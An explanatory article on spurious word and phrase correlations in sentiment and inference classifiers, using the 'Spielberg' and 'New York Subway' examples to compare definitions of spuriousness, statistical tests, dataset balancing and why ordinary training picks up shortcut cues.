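# Spurious n-gram correlations in language classifiers, with the Spielberg and New York Subway example

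## What are the Spielberg and New York Subway examples?

A spurious n-gram correlation is a link between a word or short phrase and a label that holds in a language classifier's training data, although the phrase does not itself determine the label. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "Spielberg" is a unigram and "New York Subway" is a trigram. Both examples come from the opening figure of *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022). The figure shows a sentiment classifier, which sorts texts into favourable and unfavourable. The classifier treats "Spielberg" as a sign of praise and "New York Subway" as a sign of complaint, and it misclassifies the sentences containing them.

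The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) lists "shortcut learning", "group robustness" and "simplicity bias" as other names for the same problem. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes the usual intuition that spurious correlations are "useful in the training data but unreliable in general", though many papers use the term without formally defining it.

### Classifiers, word weights and test sets

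A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed set. NLTK's *Learning to Classify Text*, a textbook chapter for a Python toolkit for working with language, gives spam filtering and sorting news articles by topic as early examples. For film reviews, the labels are usually just "positive" and "negative". Developers start with texts that already have the right label. They fit the classifier to most of these texts, the training set, and hold back the rest as a test set. Accuracy is the share of test texts for which the classifier's label matches the given one.

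A simple bag-of-words model counts how often each vocabulary word occurs in a text and ignores word order. Logistic regression then learns one weight per word, which anyone can look up. To classify a text, it multiplies each word's count by the word's weight, adds the products to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability of "positive" with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A score of zero gives 50 per cent. Each occurrence of a word with weight 1 multiplies the odds of "positive" by e, about 2.7, whatever the word means, and a negative weight lowers the odds in the same way.

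BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, takes a sequence of words and computes a representation of each one that depends on the words around it. Google trained it on a large body of unlabelled text. It can then be fine-tuned into a sentiment classifier, which means training it further on examples labelled by sentiment. A fine-tuned BERT has no single number for the effect of "Spielberg" on its predictions, because that effect depends on the rest of the sentence. Measuring it requires an experiment on the model.

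Test accuracy does not reveal that a model relies on names when the test set comes from the same source as the training set. The film-review sentences that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee published in 2005 are an example. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "rotten_tomatoes"* lists 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, with 8,530 for training, 1,066 for validation (tuning the model's settings) and 1,066 for testing. Wolfram Data Repository's *Sample Data* has the same number of snippets, with a random 30 per cent as the test set and labels taken from the site's "fresh" and "rotten" ratings. If most snippets that name Spielberg are positive, a random split will leave roughly the same proportion of positive ones in the training and test sets. A classifier that relies on the name will then tend to score better on the test set than one that ignores it.

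In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) note that the correlation between Spielberg's name and positive reviews often does no harm to measured accuracy, but if he makes a bad film, the classifier may label its negative reviews as positive. (This is Zhao Wang; Tianlu Wang led the 2022 paper.) NLTK's chapter gives the general rule that the more the test examples resemble the training examples, the less the score tells anyone about performance on other data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on news, the chapter's stricter test uses fiction.

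The same chapter includes a small example of a classifier that uses names as evidence. The classifier checks each film review for the 2,000 most frequent words in the collection and reaches 81 per cent accuracy on 100 test reviews. The most informative word is "outstanding", which favours positive reviews by 11.1 to 1. It is followed by "seagal" (7.7 to 1 towards negative), "wonderfully" (6.8 to 1 towards positive) and "damon" (5.9 to 1 towards positive). Two actors' surnames rank alongside words of praise, which cannot be seen from the accuracy figure alone. The ranking is also not very stable, because the exercise shuffles the reviews at random. A University of Pittsburgh course page tells students not to be alarmed if Matt Damon is missing from their list.

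### The two sentences

The Spielberg sentence in Wang and colleagues' figure begins "Spielberg is a great spinner of a yarn" and continues "however this time he just didn't do it for me". This is clearly negative, but the model predicts Positive. The subway sentence is about "the benefits of a New York Subway system", namely that a person can get around "without being stuck in traffic" and that the trains "are faster than buses". The prediction is Negative, although the sentence is clearly favourable.

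Wang and colleagues attribute both errors to the names. They write that "Spielberg" has "high co-occurrences" with positive labels in the training data, and "New York Subway" with negative ones, and that the model uses these names as shortcuts, or spurious cues.

Wang and colleagues do not identify the model that made the figure's predictions or the dataset it was trained on, and they do not report how often either phrase occurs with either label. A preprint with the same title, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), shows the same figure with the two phrases in bold, but it also gives no counts. The appendix of the published version contains only the form that human annotators filled in.

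One can try to guess the dataset from the experiments. Wang and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on 67,349 film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and on Amazon reviews of kitchen goods and electronics. They used Yelp reviews only to compare how a model trained on film reviews behaves on other kinds of reviews. None of the training sets seems likely to contain many complaints about the New York subway. A few film reviews may well mention it, but a strong correlation with negative labels would be surprising.

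The phrase "New York Subway" also fits awkwardly with the paper's own method of finding shortcuts, which works mostly on single words. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that the method extends easily to longer phrases, but every shortcut they print is a single word. Their printed shortcuts for film reviews include "recycled", "seal" and "sitcom" but not "Spielberg". That omission proves little, because the printed list is only the top of a longer one. Their wording is stronger evidence. They explain the method by "assuming" that "Spielberg" is a shortcut, and later write that it "could be" an important word for film reviews. Both example sentences may be real model outputs, but on the published evidence they are illustrations.

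### Where "Spielberg" comes from

Earlier work supports the Spielberg example better than the subway example. Two years earlier, Wang and Culotta had fitted a bag-of-words logistic regression to Pang and Lee's film-review sentences. They call the dataset IMDB, but its 10,662 sentences match the Rotten Tomatoes collection. They plotted eight words with large weights. The positive words were "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". The negative words were "boring" and "failure", but also "heavy" and "seagal", which refers to Steven Seagal, an actor known mostly for martial-arts films. "Seagal" had a larger weight than "failure".

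In at least one known model, trained on a known dataset, the name "Spielberg" carried a large positive weight. Wang and Culotta's explanation is that many of Spielberg's films have good reviews. They give no count for his name, but they remark that some spurious positive words appear in 20 positive documents and only a few negative ones. This suggests that a couple of dozen sentences in a collection of more than ten thousand can be enough to put a word among the model's strongest features.

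Wang and colleagues cite this paper as earlier work on finding shortcuts. They don't credit it for the name, but they appear to have borrowed it from there. The paper's evidence does not carry over to BERT, because a word's weight in a logistic regression does not show how BERT uses that word after fine-tuning on other data.

"New York Subway" has no comparable ancestor among Wang and Culotta's examples. What it lacks is easiest to see beside a case where the experimenters put the correlation in themselves. For *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the researchers filtered restaurant reviews so that those mentioning ambiance were all positive and those not mentioning it all negative. They kept 4,038 reviews for training and tested on 4,279 counterexamples. Here nobody has to take the co-occurrence on trust. (The word "ambiance", as it happens, also heads the list of shortcuts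 that Wang and colleagues print for Yelp.)

### Would another name change the prediction?

Even with the counts, a wrong prediction would not show that the name caused it. The Spielberg sentence contains "great", a strong sign of praise, while its criticism is in an idiom whose words are mostly not negative individually. A classifier trained on data without the name could easily predict Positive. The subway sentence contains "stuck in traffic", and a model that gives too little weight to "without" might predict Negative for any city's trains.

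Swapping the name while keeping every other word the same shows whether the name affects the prediction. Suppose a bag-of-words model has these invented weights: 1.2 for "great", 1.0 for "Spielberg", and −1.5 for all the remaining words together. The score is 0.7, which gives a 67 per cent probability of "positive". Replacing "Spielberg" with a name of weight zero lowers the score to −0.3 and the probability to 43 per cent, so the label changes to "negative". Since "great" appears in both versions, it isn't enough to cause the error without the name.

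If "great" has a weight of 2.0 instead, the same swap takes the probability from 82 per cent to 62. The label stays Positive, so the model would have made this mistake about any director, yet the name adds as much to the score as it did before. Someone who looked only at labels would conclude that the name has no effect. It therefore helps to compare the probabilities too, across many sentences, because a single sentence may lie close to the 50 per cent line or far from it.

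Wang and colleagues show this test in a diagram of their method. Replacing "Spielberg" with "Lee" or "Scott" in the yarn sentence changes the prediction from Positive to Negative. If those are actual outputs, they resolve the worry about "great", at least for this sentence. But the diagram doesn't identify the model, and it shows only two substitutes in one sentence. Lee and Scott are also directors' surnames, so if the training reviews criticized a director named Lee, the name "Lee" would account for part of the change. Testing more names, including some that never occur in the training data, would help separate the effect of removing "Spielberg" from the effect of adding another name.

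A related comparison uses no model and checks whether swapping the name changes the *correct* label. In slides for the AKBC conference, the researcher He He pairs "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" with "Zhang's new film is brilliant". Both are positive. Wang and Culotta look for similar near-pairs in existing data, and match a snippet about smooth work "under the direction of spielberg" with one about something that works "under the direction of kevin". Both are labeled positive, which is evidence that the name is a spurious cue. Only a model's predictions provide evidence about whether that model uses the name as a shortcut.

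Even if swapping out Spielberg's name cleanly flipped the prediction, that wouldn't show where the model got the association. BERT is pretrained on a great deal of text and may have picked up some of Spielberg's reputation there. Wang and colleagues attribute the association to co-occurrence with labels in the training data, so testing their explanation requires counting how often the name appears with each label, as well as doing the swap.

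The subway sentence is harder to test than the Spielberg one. It also contains "subway trains", so replacing only the trigram "New York Subway" leaves part of the suspected cue in place. The classifier could also be responding to just one part of the trigram. Changing "New York" to "Boston" tests the city, and changing "subway" to "metro" in both places tests the word for the trains. If either change shifts the prediction as much as replacing the whole trigram does, the cue is a shorter n-gram than the one in the figure.

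## When is a word's correlation with a label spurious?

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither thing causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor that affects both. Researchers who study classifiers seldom use the word so strictly. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read an initial sample of 65 papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. In most of the papers, a correlation counted as spurious for one of four practical reasons: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on unseen data, a person would not use it, or using it does harm.

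One of these objections can apply to a correlation when another does not. Wang and Culotta give the example of words for ethnic groups in a classifier that detects toxic comments. Such words can correlate with the label "toxic" because the groups are often targets of harassment. That correlation might hold in new comments and still lead the classifier to flag harmless remarks about the same people.

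The broadest definition is purely statistical. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, calls an attribute A spuriously correlated with a label Y if the label is more common or less common among texts with the attribute than among all texts, or P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). If half of all film reviews are positive, but 90 per cent of those containing "amazing" and 60 per cent of those containing "Spielberg" are, both words are spuriously correlated with the positive label by this definition. *UNMASK* distinguishes these attributes from the ones a trained model relies on, which may be a smaller set.

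This works as a list of words to investigate, but it includes both "amazing" and "Spielberg", which most people feel are different. Four papers try to explain the difference or deny that it matters. Five words show where they disagree: "Spielberg" and "amazing" in film reviews, "pizza" and "delicious" in restaurant reviews, and "not" in either.

### Would the word help to decide the label?

Wang and Culotta call a word's correlation with a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in assigning the label. Otherwise, they call it spurious. They also ask how likely the label would be to change if another word replaced the original. "Amazing" and "delicious" have genuine correlations, while "Spielberg" and "pizza" have spurious ones.

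In practice, two annotators judged whether words that had large weights in the classifiers were spurious or genuine. Their raw agreement was about 96 per cent, and most disagreements came from slang and abbreviations. For the film reviews, they labelled 90 words, about a third, as spurious and 174 as genuine.

High agreement between two people shows that they share the intuition, but it doesn't help with words whose effect depends on context. Wang and Culotta mention "joke", which is favourable in a sentence about someone who tells funny jokes and unfavourable in "This movie is a joke". "Not" is harder still, because removing it makes "not good" favourable and "not bad" unfavourable. The word helps determine the label in both phrases but doesn't favour either label on its own, and a choice between "genuine" and "spurious" can't capture that.

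This definition implies removing the spurious words and keeping the genuine ones. Wang and Culotta did roughly this, comparing similar sentences to estimate which words were most likely to be spurious.

### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious if the task requires understanding language. Their ideal is a "competency problem", in which no word on its own carries any information about the label. With two labels, exactly half the texts containing any given word would have each label.

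They argue that context can always reverse a word's contribution. "Amazing" can occur in a negated sentence, a sarcastic one, or a complaint such as "it's amazing that anyone paid for this", so a competent reader wouldn't settle on "positive" from that word alone. Any correlation between one of the five test words and a label is therefore spurious.

Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" predicts praise in real reviews, and they say that exploiting the correlation is useful for sorting those reviews accurately. But if the goal is to build a machine that understands how people express sentiment, the word is a distraction that the test has to control for. Their definition is mainly a standard for datasets meant to measure understanding, which makes it less extreme than it first sounds.

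Gardner and colleagues also make their own exception. In one grammatical task, a computer must decide whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it. The pair "have" and "of" almost always goes with one answer, and they say this is not an artifact because the rules of English nearly determine the answer. That seems right, but recognizing the exception takes knowledge of English, so even here counting alone can't establish which correlations are spurious.

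#### The z-statistic

Counting can at least show which words depart from the ideal by more than chance. Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for this:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation from p₀, so z is the number of such deviations between p̂ and p₀.

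If a word occurs in 20 positive sentences and 2 negative ones, then n is 22, p̂ is 20/22 or about 0.909, and p₀ is 0.5. The denominator is √(0.25/22), about 0.107, and z is 0.409/0.107, or about 3.8. A fair coin tossed 22 times would land heads at least 20 times in about one of every 16,500 attempts.

That result is not conclusive, because a dataset has many words and a few will look suspicious by chance. Gardner and colleagues apply the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They correct for all 28,000 words in the vocabulary, which raises the threshold to a z of about 5, and the invented word would fall below that.

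Some real words easily exceed the threshold. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) count 2,368 SNLI training pairs that contain "nobody" and are labeled "contradiction", against 13 with any other label. With three labels, p₀ is one third, so z is about 68.

Earlier studies often ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which gives the same order as p̂ when the labels are balanced. A word that occurs once, in a positive review, then gets the top score of 100 per cent, although its z-statistic is only 1. The z-statistic also identifies very common words that correlate only slightly with a label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the two highest z-statistics for the neutral label, and few people would have thought to check them.

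#### Why more data does not help

Gardner and colleagues explain these tilts with a simple model of how people collect data. Someone draws a sentence from an ideal, balanced source. If it contains "amazing" and is negative, the person throws it back with probability r and draws again. Suppose the source yields 100 positive and 100 negative sentences with the word, and r is 0.9. All 100 positive sentences survive but only 10 negative ones do, so the positive share is 100/110, or 0.909. In general it is

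p = 1 / (2 − r)

which rises from one half when r is 0 to 1 when r is 1. The invented word with its 20 positive and 2 negative sentences matches r = 0.9 exactly. Gardner and colleagues do not claim that annotators really think this way, only that the outcome looks as if they did.

Collecting more sentences in the same way doesn't change p, but z grows with the square root of n. With four times as much data, the invented word would occur in 80 positive and 8 negative sentences. The positive share would still be 91 per cent, but z would double to 7.7, which exceeds the threshold. A word with only 52 per cent positive occurrences would exceed it after about 15,400 occurrences. So the larger the dataset, the more of its words exceed the threshold. Gardner and colleagues saw this in SNLI, where a random 24 per cent of the training data had many fewer detectable artifacts than the whole.

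They conclude that realistic datasets deviate more from the ideal as they grow. This is true if deviation is measured by the number of words with a detectable tilt towards one label. But the tilt of any one word stays the same, and a bigger dataset only gives better evidence of it. The count also doesn't show whether a model trained on the bigger dataset relies more on a word that appears with one label 52 per cent of the time.

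The natural remedy under this definition is to change the data until each word occurs equally often with each label. Deleting every word with a spurious correlation would leave hardly any words in a large enough dataset. Even Serrano and colleagues, who build on the argument, accept it only for two tasks where they consider it relatively uncontroversial, and sentiment classification is not one of them. The two tasks are inference between sentences, as in SNLI, and recognizing duplicate questions. In both, the label depends on how two texts relate, so a word that merely appears somewhere in the pair shouldn't determine it.

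### Informative words and invariant labels

Jacob Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* replies directly to Gardner and colleagues. A word is *informative* if the mix of labels differs between texts with the word and texts without it. A label is *invariant* to a word if changing the word doesn't change the label. The z-statistic measures only informativeness. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that either property can hold without the other.

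Every sentence in the toy language has a topic, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza is delicious". The verb may be negated. Sentiment depends on the verb and the adjective and never on the topic. A number α between −1 and 1 controls how topics pair with opinions:

- praise for pizza and complaints about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4
- complaints about pizza and praise for sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4

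If α is 0.8, then 45 per cent of sentences praise pizza and 5 per cent complain about it, so 90 per cent of the pizza sentences are positive. The word "pizza" is therefore highly informative about the label, but changing "the pizza is delicious" to "the sushi is delicious" leaves the sentence positive. "Spielberg" follows the same pattern. Balancing the data sets α to zero and removes the correlation.

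To account for negation, let β₊ be the share of positive sentences with a plain verb, and β₋ the share of negative sentences with a plain verb. Suppose both are 0.9, so one sentence in ten is negated whatever its sentiment. "Isn't" is then equally common in praise and complaint and carries no information about the label by itself, although adding it to a sentence reverses the label. But 90 per cent of the sentences with "delicious" are positive. This correlation arises without anyone discarding sentences, because people say what they mean more often than they negate the opposite.

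Setting β₋ to 0.1 makes "delicious" uninformative, because most complaints then take the form "isn't delicious", but "isn't" now appears in 90 per cent of complaints and 10 per cent of praise. Both words are uninformative only when β₊ and β₋ are both one half, which means that half of all sentences are negated. Restaurant reviewers don't negate half their sentences, and a richer grammar would add further conditions of the same kind.

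Eisenstein finds Gardner and colleagues' focus on annotators' bias and priming too narrow, because ordinary language produces informative words even without them. He thinks a correlation is worth removing when the word is both informative about the label and one to which the label is invariant. This applies to "pizza" and "Spielberg" but not to "amazing", "delicious" or "not". He adds that reviewers who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism.

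Eisenstein's criterion requires knowing which changes to a text leave its label unchanged. Word counts cannot provide this knowledge of the task, and he argues that no meaningful definition of spuriousness can do without it. For film reviews the knowledge is easy to come by, since everybody understands that an actor's name is not an opinion. He also points out that the criterion does not distinguish "isn't" from "delicious", because changing either can change the label. Researchers who object to a link between negation and complaint, but not to one between "delicious" and praise, need some further reason.

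### Irrelevant words and necessary words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, supply a way to treat negation differently. They describe a word by two probabilities, which they take from the study of causation:

- The *probability of necessity* concerns texts that contain the word and have the label. It is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced this one.
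- The *probability of sufficiency* concerns texts that lack the word and have a different label. It is the chance that putting the word in would produce the label.

Spuriousness is defined as 1 minus the probability of sufficiency, averaged over contexts.

"Spielberg" scores zero on both, because swapping the name doesn't change a review's sentiment and adding it to a negative review doesn't make the review positive. Its spuriousness is therefore 1, and Joshi and colleagues call such words irrelevant.

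The word "not" behaves differently. One of the paper's examples pairs "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" with "The differential will not grow", which contradicts it. If a blank replaces "not", readers can't tell what the label should be. But adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence pair won't reliably create a contradiction. The word therefore has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency, which makes it both necessary and, in the paper's sense, spurious.

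To estimate necessity, they had a language model replace the feature in 20 random examples, then relabelled the results by hand. The estimate was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap (where the second sentence reuses the words of the first) and 0 for punctuation. The margin of error with 20 examples is wide, but hardly wide enough to explain the difference between 0.8 and 0.

"Amazing" and "delicious" are mostly sufficient for a positive label, because changing the adjective in a typical negative sentence to "delicious" makes the sentence positive. There are exceptions, however, and strictly speaking any spuriousness above zero makes a word spurious. Joshi and colleagues admit that this could make every word spurious, much as Gardner and colleagues hold, and suggest treating a word as non-spurious in practice if its spuriousness is low.

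A word's irrelevance to the label also holds only on average. They note that "Titanic" can matter in a sentence like "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the title serves as a standard of comparison. "Spielberg" does the same in "he's no Spielberg". Such sentences are presumably rare enough that a classifier loses little accuracy by ignoring the name.

The table below applies the four definitions to the test words, assuming that each word correlates with a label in the training data. No paper discusses all five words, so several entries are inferences from the definitions.

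| Word | Wang and Culotta | Gardner and colleagues | Eisenstein | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg", "pizza" | spurious | spurious | spurious | spurious and irrelevant |
| "amazing", "delicious" | genuine | spurious | not spurious | not spurious in practice |
| "not" | unclear | spurious | not spurious | spurious but necessary |

All four agree about "Spielberg" and "pizza". They disagree about "not", but partly over terminology, since Eisenstein and Joshi and colleagues both want a classifier to use the word. In the slides *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (2022), He He, one of Joshi's coauthors, says that a model should be invariant to irrelevant features and sensitive to necessary ones. Deleting "Spielberg" from every review leaves the opinions intact, but deleting "not" turns "not good" into "good", and no classifier could then tell the two apart. Joshi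 and colleagues object to a model's use of "not" only when the model ignores the rest of the sentence, for instance by predicting "negative" whenever the word appears.

### Three ways to get a correlation without an effect

If a name correlates with the label but has no effect on it, something else must connect them. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes how this can happen and includes films among its examples.

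A word can correlate with a label because both have a common cause. For example, fans of romantic comedies may rate all films higher than fans of horror do. Reviewers' tastes then affect both which films they review and how highly they rate them, so "Hugh Grant" will appear more often in favourable reviews even if his films are no better than others. Joshi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for "Titanic": search engines return positive reviews for famous films, so a collection built from search results will link the title with praise.

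Spielberg himself is probably a further cause of the correlation between "Spielberg" and positive labels. If he makes better films than most directors, his directing causes some of the praise. His name in the review adds nothing to that praise, so the word is not a genuine cue.

**Selection of examples.** The rule for choosing which examples to include can create a correlation. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies reach that number, but only excellent horror films do. Words typical of horror will then correlate with positive reviews in the dataset, though among all films they might have no correlation with the label or might correlate with negative reviews.

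A label can produce a feature of the text, as when a critic decides on a rating first and then writes a review to fit it, which is often the case. In an example from slides by He, three favourable review sentences end in an exclamation mark and three unfavourable ones do not. A plausible reason is that enthusiastic critics use exclamation marks. Deleting the mark leaves the verdict unchanged, and the rule that an exclamation mark means a favourable review fails on "Complete waste of two hours of my time!"

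Veitch and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which the rating and the genre together influence the text. For example, Adam Sandler might appear in good comedies and in bad films of other kinds. In an invented set of 70 reviews that name him, 30 of the 35 reviews of comedies are favourable, but only 5 of the 35 reviews of other films are. Overall, his name occurs in 35 favourable and 35 unfavourable reviews, so its z is zero. Yet among these reviews, knowing that the film is a comedy raises the chance of a favourable review from 50 to 86 per cent. A test of single words would miss "Sandler", although a classifier that combines words could use it.

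It is often debatable whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. In the Rotten Tomatoes collection, the label is the critic's own "fresh" or "rotten" rating, so it is natural to say that the opinion came before the text. When a hired annotator reads a sentence and then labels it, the text comes first. Eisenstein notes that many tasks fit either description. Veitch and colleagues show that the right way to train a model to ignore a feature depends on the direction of causation.

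A word can also correlate with a label both because of its meaning and because of an accident of data collection. Annotators who have to write a contradiction for an inference dataset often just negate the sentence they are given. Joshi and colleagues point out that "not" then predicts contradiction partly because of what it means and partly because of that habit. Ideally, one would remove only the part of the correlation that comes from the habit, but label counts don't separate the two.

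### Balancing the data instead of removing words

Since deleting "not" is out of the question, one might balance the data so that no single word predicts a label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this is either too little or too much. Their smallest example has four training phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
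| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the dataset meets Gardner and colleagues' ideal. A model can still get every phrase right by memorizing the word pairs. Given "not very good", it then predicts "positive" because the phrase contains "very good". Context can reverse the meaning of a pair of words, just as it can for a single word, so by the same reasoning the correlation between "very good" and the positive label is also spurious.

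"New", "York" and "Subway" could each be perfectly balanced across labels even if the phrase "New York Subway" appeared only in complaints. Serrano and colleagues found something similar in real data, where adjusting the training examples to balance single words strengthened the link between some bigrams and labels.

Balancing longer and longer phrases eventually makes the task impossible to learn. If every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is equally common with each label, the texts contain no information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove the spurious correlations and keep enough of the useful ones.

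Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that perfectly balanced data is desirable. Texts leave a great deal unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with defaults, for example that people are happy when they receive a gift. A model trained on such data would have no defaults. By this reasoning, even "Spielberg" has some value, because "positive" may well be the better guess for a sentence that names him and gives no other hint of an opinion. But Schwartz and Stanovsky are not entirely consistent, because they also recommend that a model abstain or ask for clarification when the context is insufficient. Abstaining seems more honest when a sentence contains no opinion.

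Veitch and colleagues say that whether it is reasonable to use genre to predict sentiment depends on the application. The same is true of directors. A website that sorts thousands of reviews by sentiment might keep "Spielberg" as a feature for a small gain in accuracy. A studio that wants to know how critics received Spielberg's latest film should remove the name, because a classifier that treats it as evidence of a positive review will overstate the praise.

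## How does a model come to rely on such a word?

The simplest way for a classifier to learn word weights is to count. Naive Bayes, the method used in the NLTK example where "seagal" ranked alongside "outstanding", works this way. It compares how often each word occurs in positive and negative training texts and turns the ratio into a weight. To classify a new text, it adds up the weights of the words. It is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence.

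### A worked example

Take an invented training set with as many positive sentences as negative ones, and the same total number of words in each class. If a word occurs n₊ times in positive sentences and n₋ times in negative ones, its weight is

w = ln((n₊ + 1) / (n₋ + 1))

Adding the two ones is called add-one smoothing. Without them, a word that occurs only once, in a positive sentence, would have an infinite weight and would determine the label of any sentence containing it. The counts below are also invented.

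| Word | In positive sentences | In negative sentences | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" | 20 | 2 | ln(21/3) ≈ +1.95 |
| "tired" | 4 | 10 | ln(5/11) ≈ −0.79 |
| a name not in the training set | 0 | 0 | ln(1/1) = 0 |

If "made", "a" and "film" are equally common in both classes, their weights are zero, and "Spielberg made a tired film" scores about 1.16, which corresponds to a 76 per cent probability of "positive". Replacing "Spielberg" with an unseen name lowers the score to −0.79 and the probability to 31 per cent. The director's name therefore outweighs "tired", the only word in the sentence that expresses an opinion.

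To outweigh the name, "tired" would need a ratio of more than 7 to 1 in the other direction. With 4 positive occurrences, that means more than 34 negative ones. Few adjectives are that one-sided, since people also write "never tired" and "tired but happy". A name that occurs 22 times can easily be more one-sided than a common critical word, partly by chance.

Naive Bayes also counts the same evidence twice. If the 20 favourable sentences about Spielberg all contain "masterpiece" as well, both words get their full weight, even though the name may add no information beyond "masterpiece". Logistic regression fits all the weights together, which avoids some of this double counting. It can still give "spielberg" a large weight, as Wang and Culotta's plot showed.

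### Why ordinary training keeps the weight

Logistic regression and neural networks usually learn by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is the technical name for ordinary training. It looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a text and yᵢ is its label. The usual loss ℓ for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when p is 99 per cent, 0.69 when p is 50 per cent, and 2.30 when p is 10 per cent.

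If no word in the 22 sentences that name Spielberg has any weight, the model gives each sentence a 50 per cent chance of being positive, and the average loss is 0.69. If only the name has weight, and that weight is ln 10 (about 2.30), the model gives each sentence a 91 per cent chance. The loss is then about 0.10 on each of the 20 positive sentences and 2.40 on each of the 2 negative ones. The average is 0.30, less than half the loss without the weight.

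Training finds this weight by following the slope of the loss downward. In logistic regression, the slope for a word that occurs once per sentence is the sum of the predicted probabilities of "positive" over all the sentences containing it, minus the number of those sentences labeled positive. At a weight of zero, the slope is 11 − 20 = −9. Because the slope is negative, training raises the weight until the predicted probabilities add up to 20.

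The name's weight also depends on the other words in the sentences. If the model can already use those words to give the positive sentences a 95 per cent chance of being positive and the negative ones a 5 per cent chance, the predicted probabilities add up to 19.1 and the slope is only −0.9, so the name gets a much smaller weight. A spurious cue therefore gets the most weight when the genuine cues are weak or hard to use, as in short review snippets whose verdict is in an idiom or a joke.

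Nothing in the loss shows that the weight for "Spielberg" is wrong, because the formula includes only texts, predicted probabilities and labels. It doesn't include the reason for a label or any sign that next year's films may be worse. If "wonderful" had occurred in the same sentences as "Spielberg", it would have had the same slope. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which shrinks the weights of rare words in particular, but the penalty would also treat the two words alike.

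The loss on the two negative sentences rises from 0.69 to 2.40. These sentences belong to the *minority group*, the examples in which the spurious cue contradicts the true label. The 20 positive sentences belong to the *majority group*, in which the cue agrees with the label. The majority group has more influence on the average loss only because it is larger.

Relying on the spurious cue also helps a model on new data from the same source. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off in regularized linear regression between the strength of the learned spurious correlation and the loss on test data. Reducing a model's reliance on the cue can therefore worsen its results on such data.

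### Cues that are easy to extract

In a bag-of-words model, every word is equally easy to use because each has its own count. A neural network has to compute its features, and some are harder to compute than others. Detecting the single word "Spielberg" is easier than recognizing that "he just didn't do it for me" is a criticism, which the network must do to classify the Spielberg sentence correctly.

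Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether this difference affects which feature a model uses. They compared a *target feature*, which always determines the label, with a spurious feature that usually accompanies it, and varied the share of training examples in which the spurious feature occurs alone, with the opposite label. Like negative sentences that name Spielberg, these examples are evidence against the cue.

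Researchers have measured how easily a classifier can extract a feature by the feature's minimum description length. This is roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's value for every example to someone who already has the model's representations. The faster a classifier learns to detect the feature, the fewer bits are needed.

The first experiment trained a small neural network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was whether the number 2 occurred anywhere. When the target feature was equally simple (whether the number 1 occurred), the network made no errors once 0.1 per cent of the training examples were counterexamples. When the target was whether the first number equalled the last, the network kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples. The first target took about 0.3 kilobits to describe and the second about 398.

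They found the same pattern in pretrained language models, which they fine-tuned to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one dataset, the target feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the sentence began with a word such as "often". Across 20 datasets, the easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples a model needed to reach near-perfect performance. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

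BERT and T5 could learn every target feature when tested on it in isolation, so an inability to learn the right feature doesn't explain why they used the spurious one. Lovering and colleagues suggest that an easy feature can keep a model from using a harder one, and that fine-tuning may not bring out a feature that is hard to extract after pretraining. They note that they haven't shown that ease of extraction *causes* a model to use a feature. They also didn't test names or sentiment, although a name is about as easy to extract as a cue can be.

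#### When the easier cue is less reliable

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that a model can choose an easy cue even when it predicts the label less well than a hard one. They distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract and use it. In their artificial data, the sign of the core feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time. The shortcut feature was less reliable, but they made it more available by multiplying its size.

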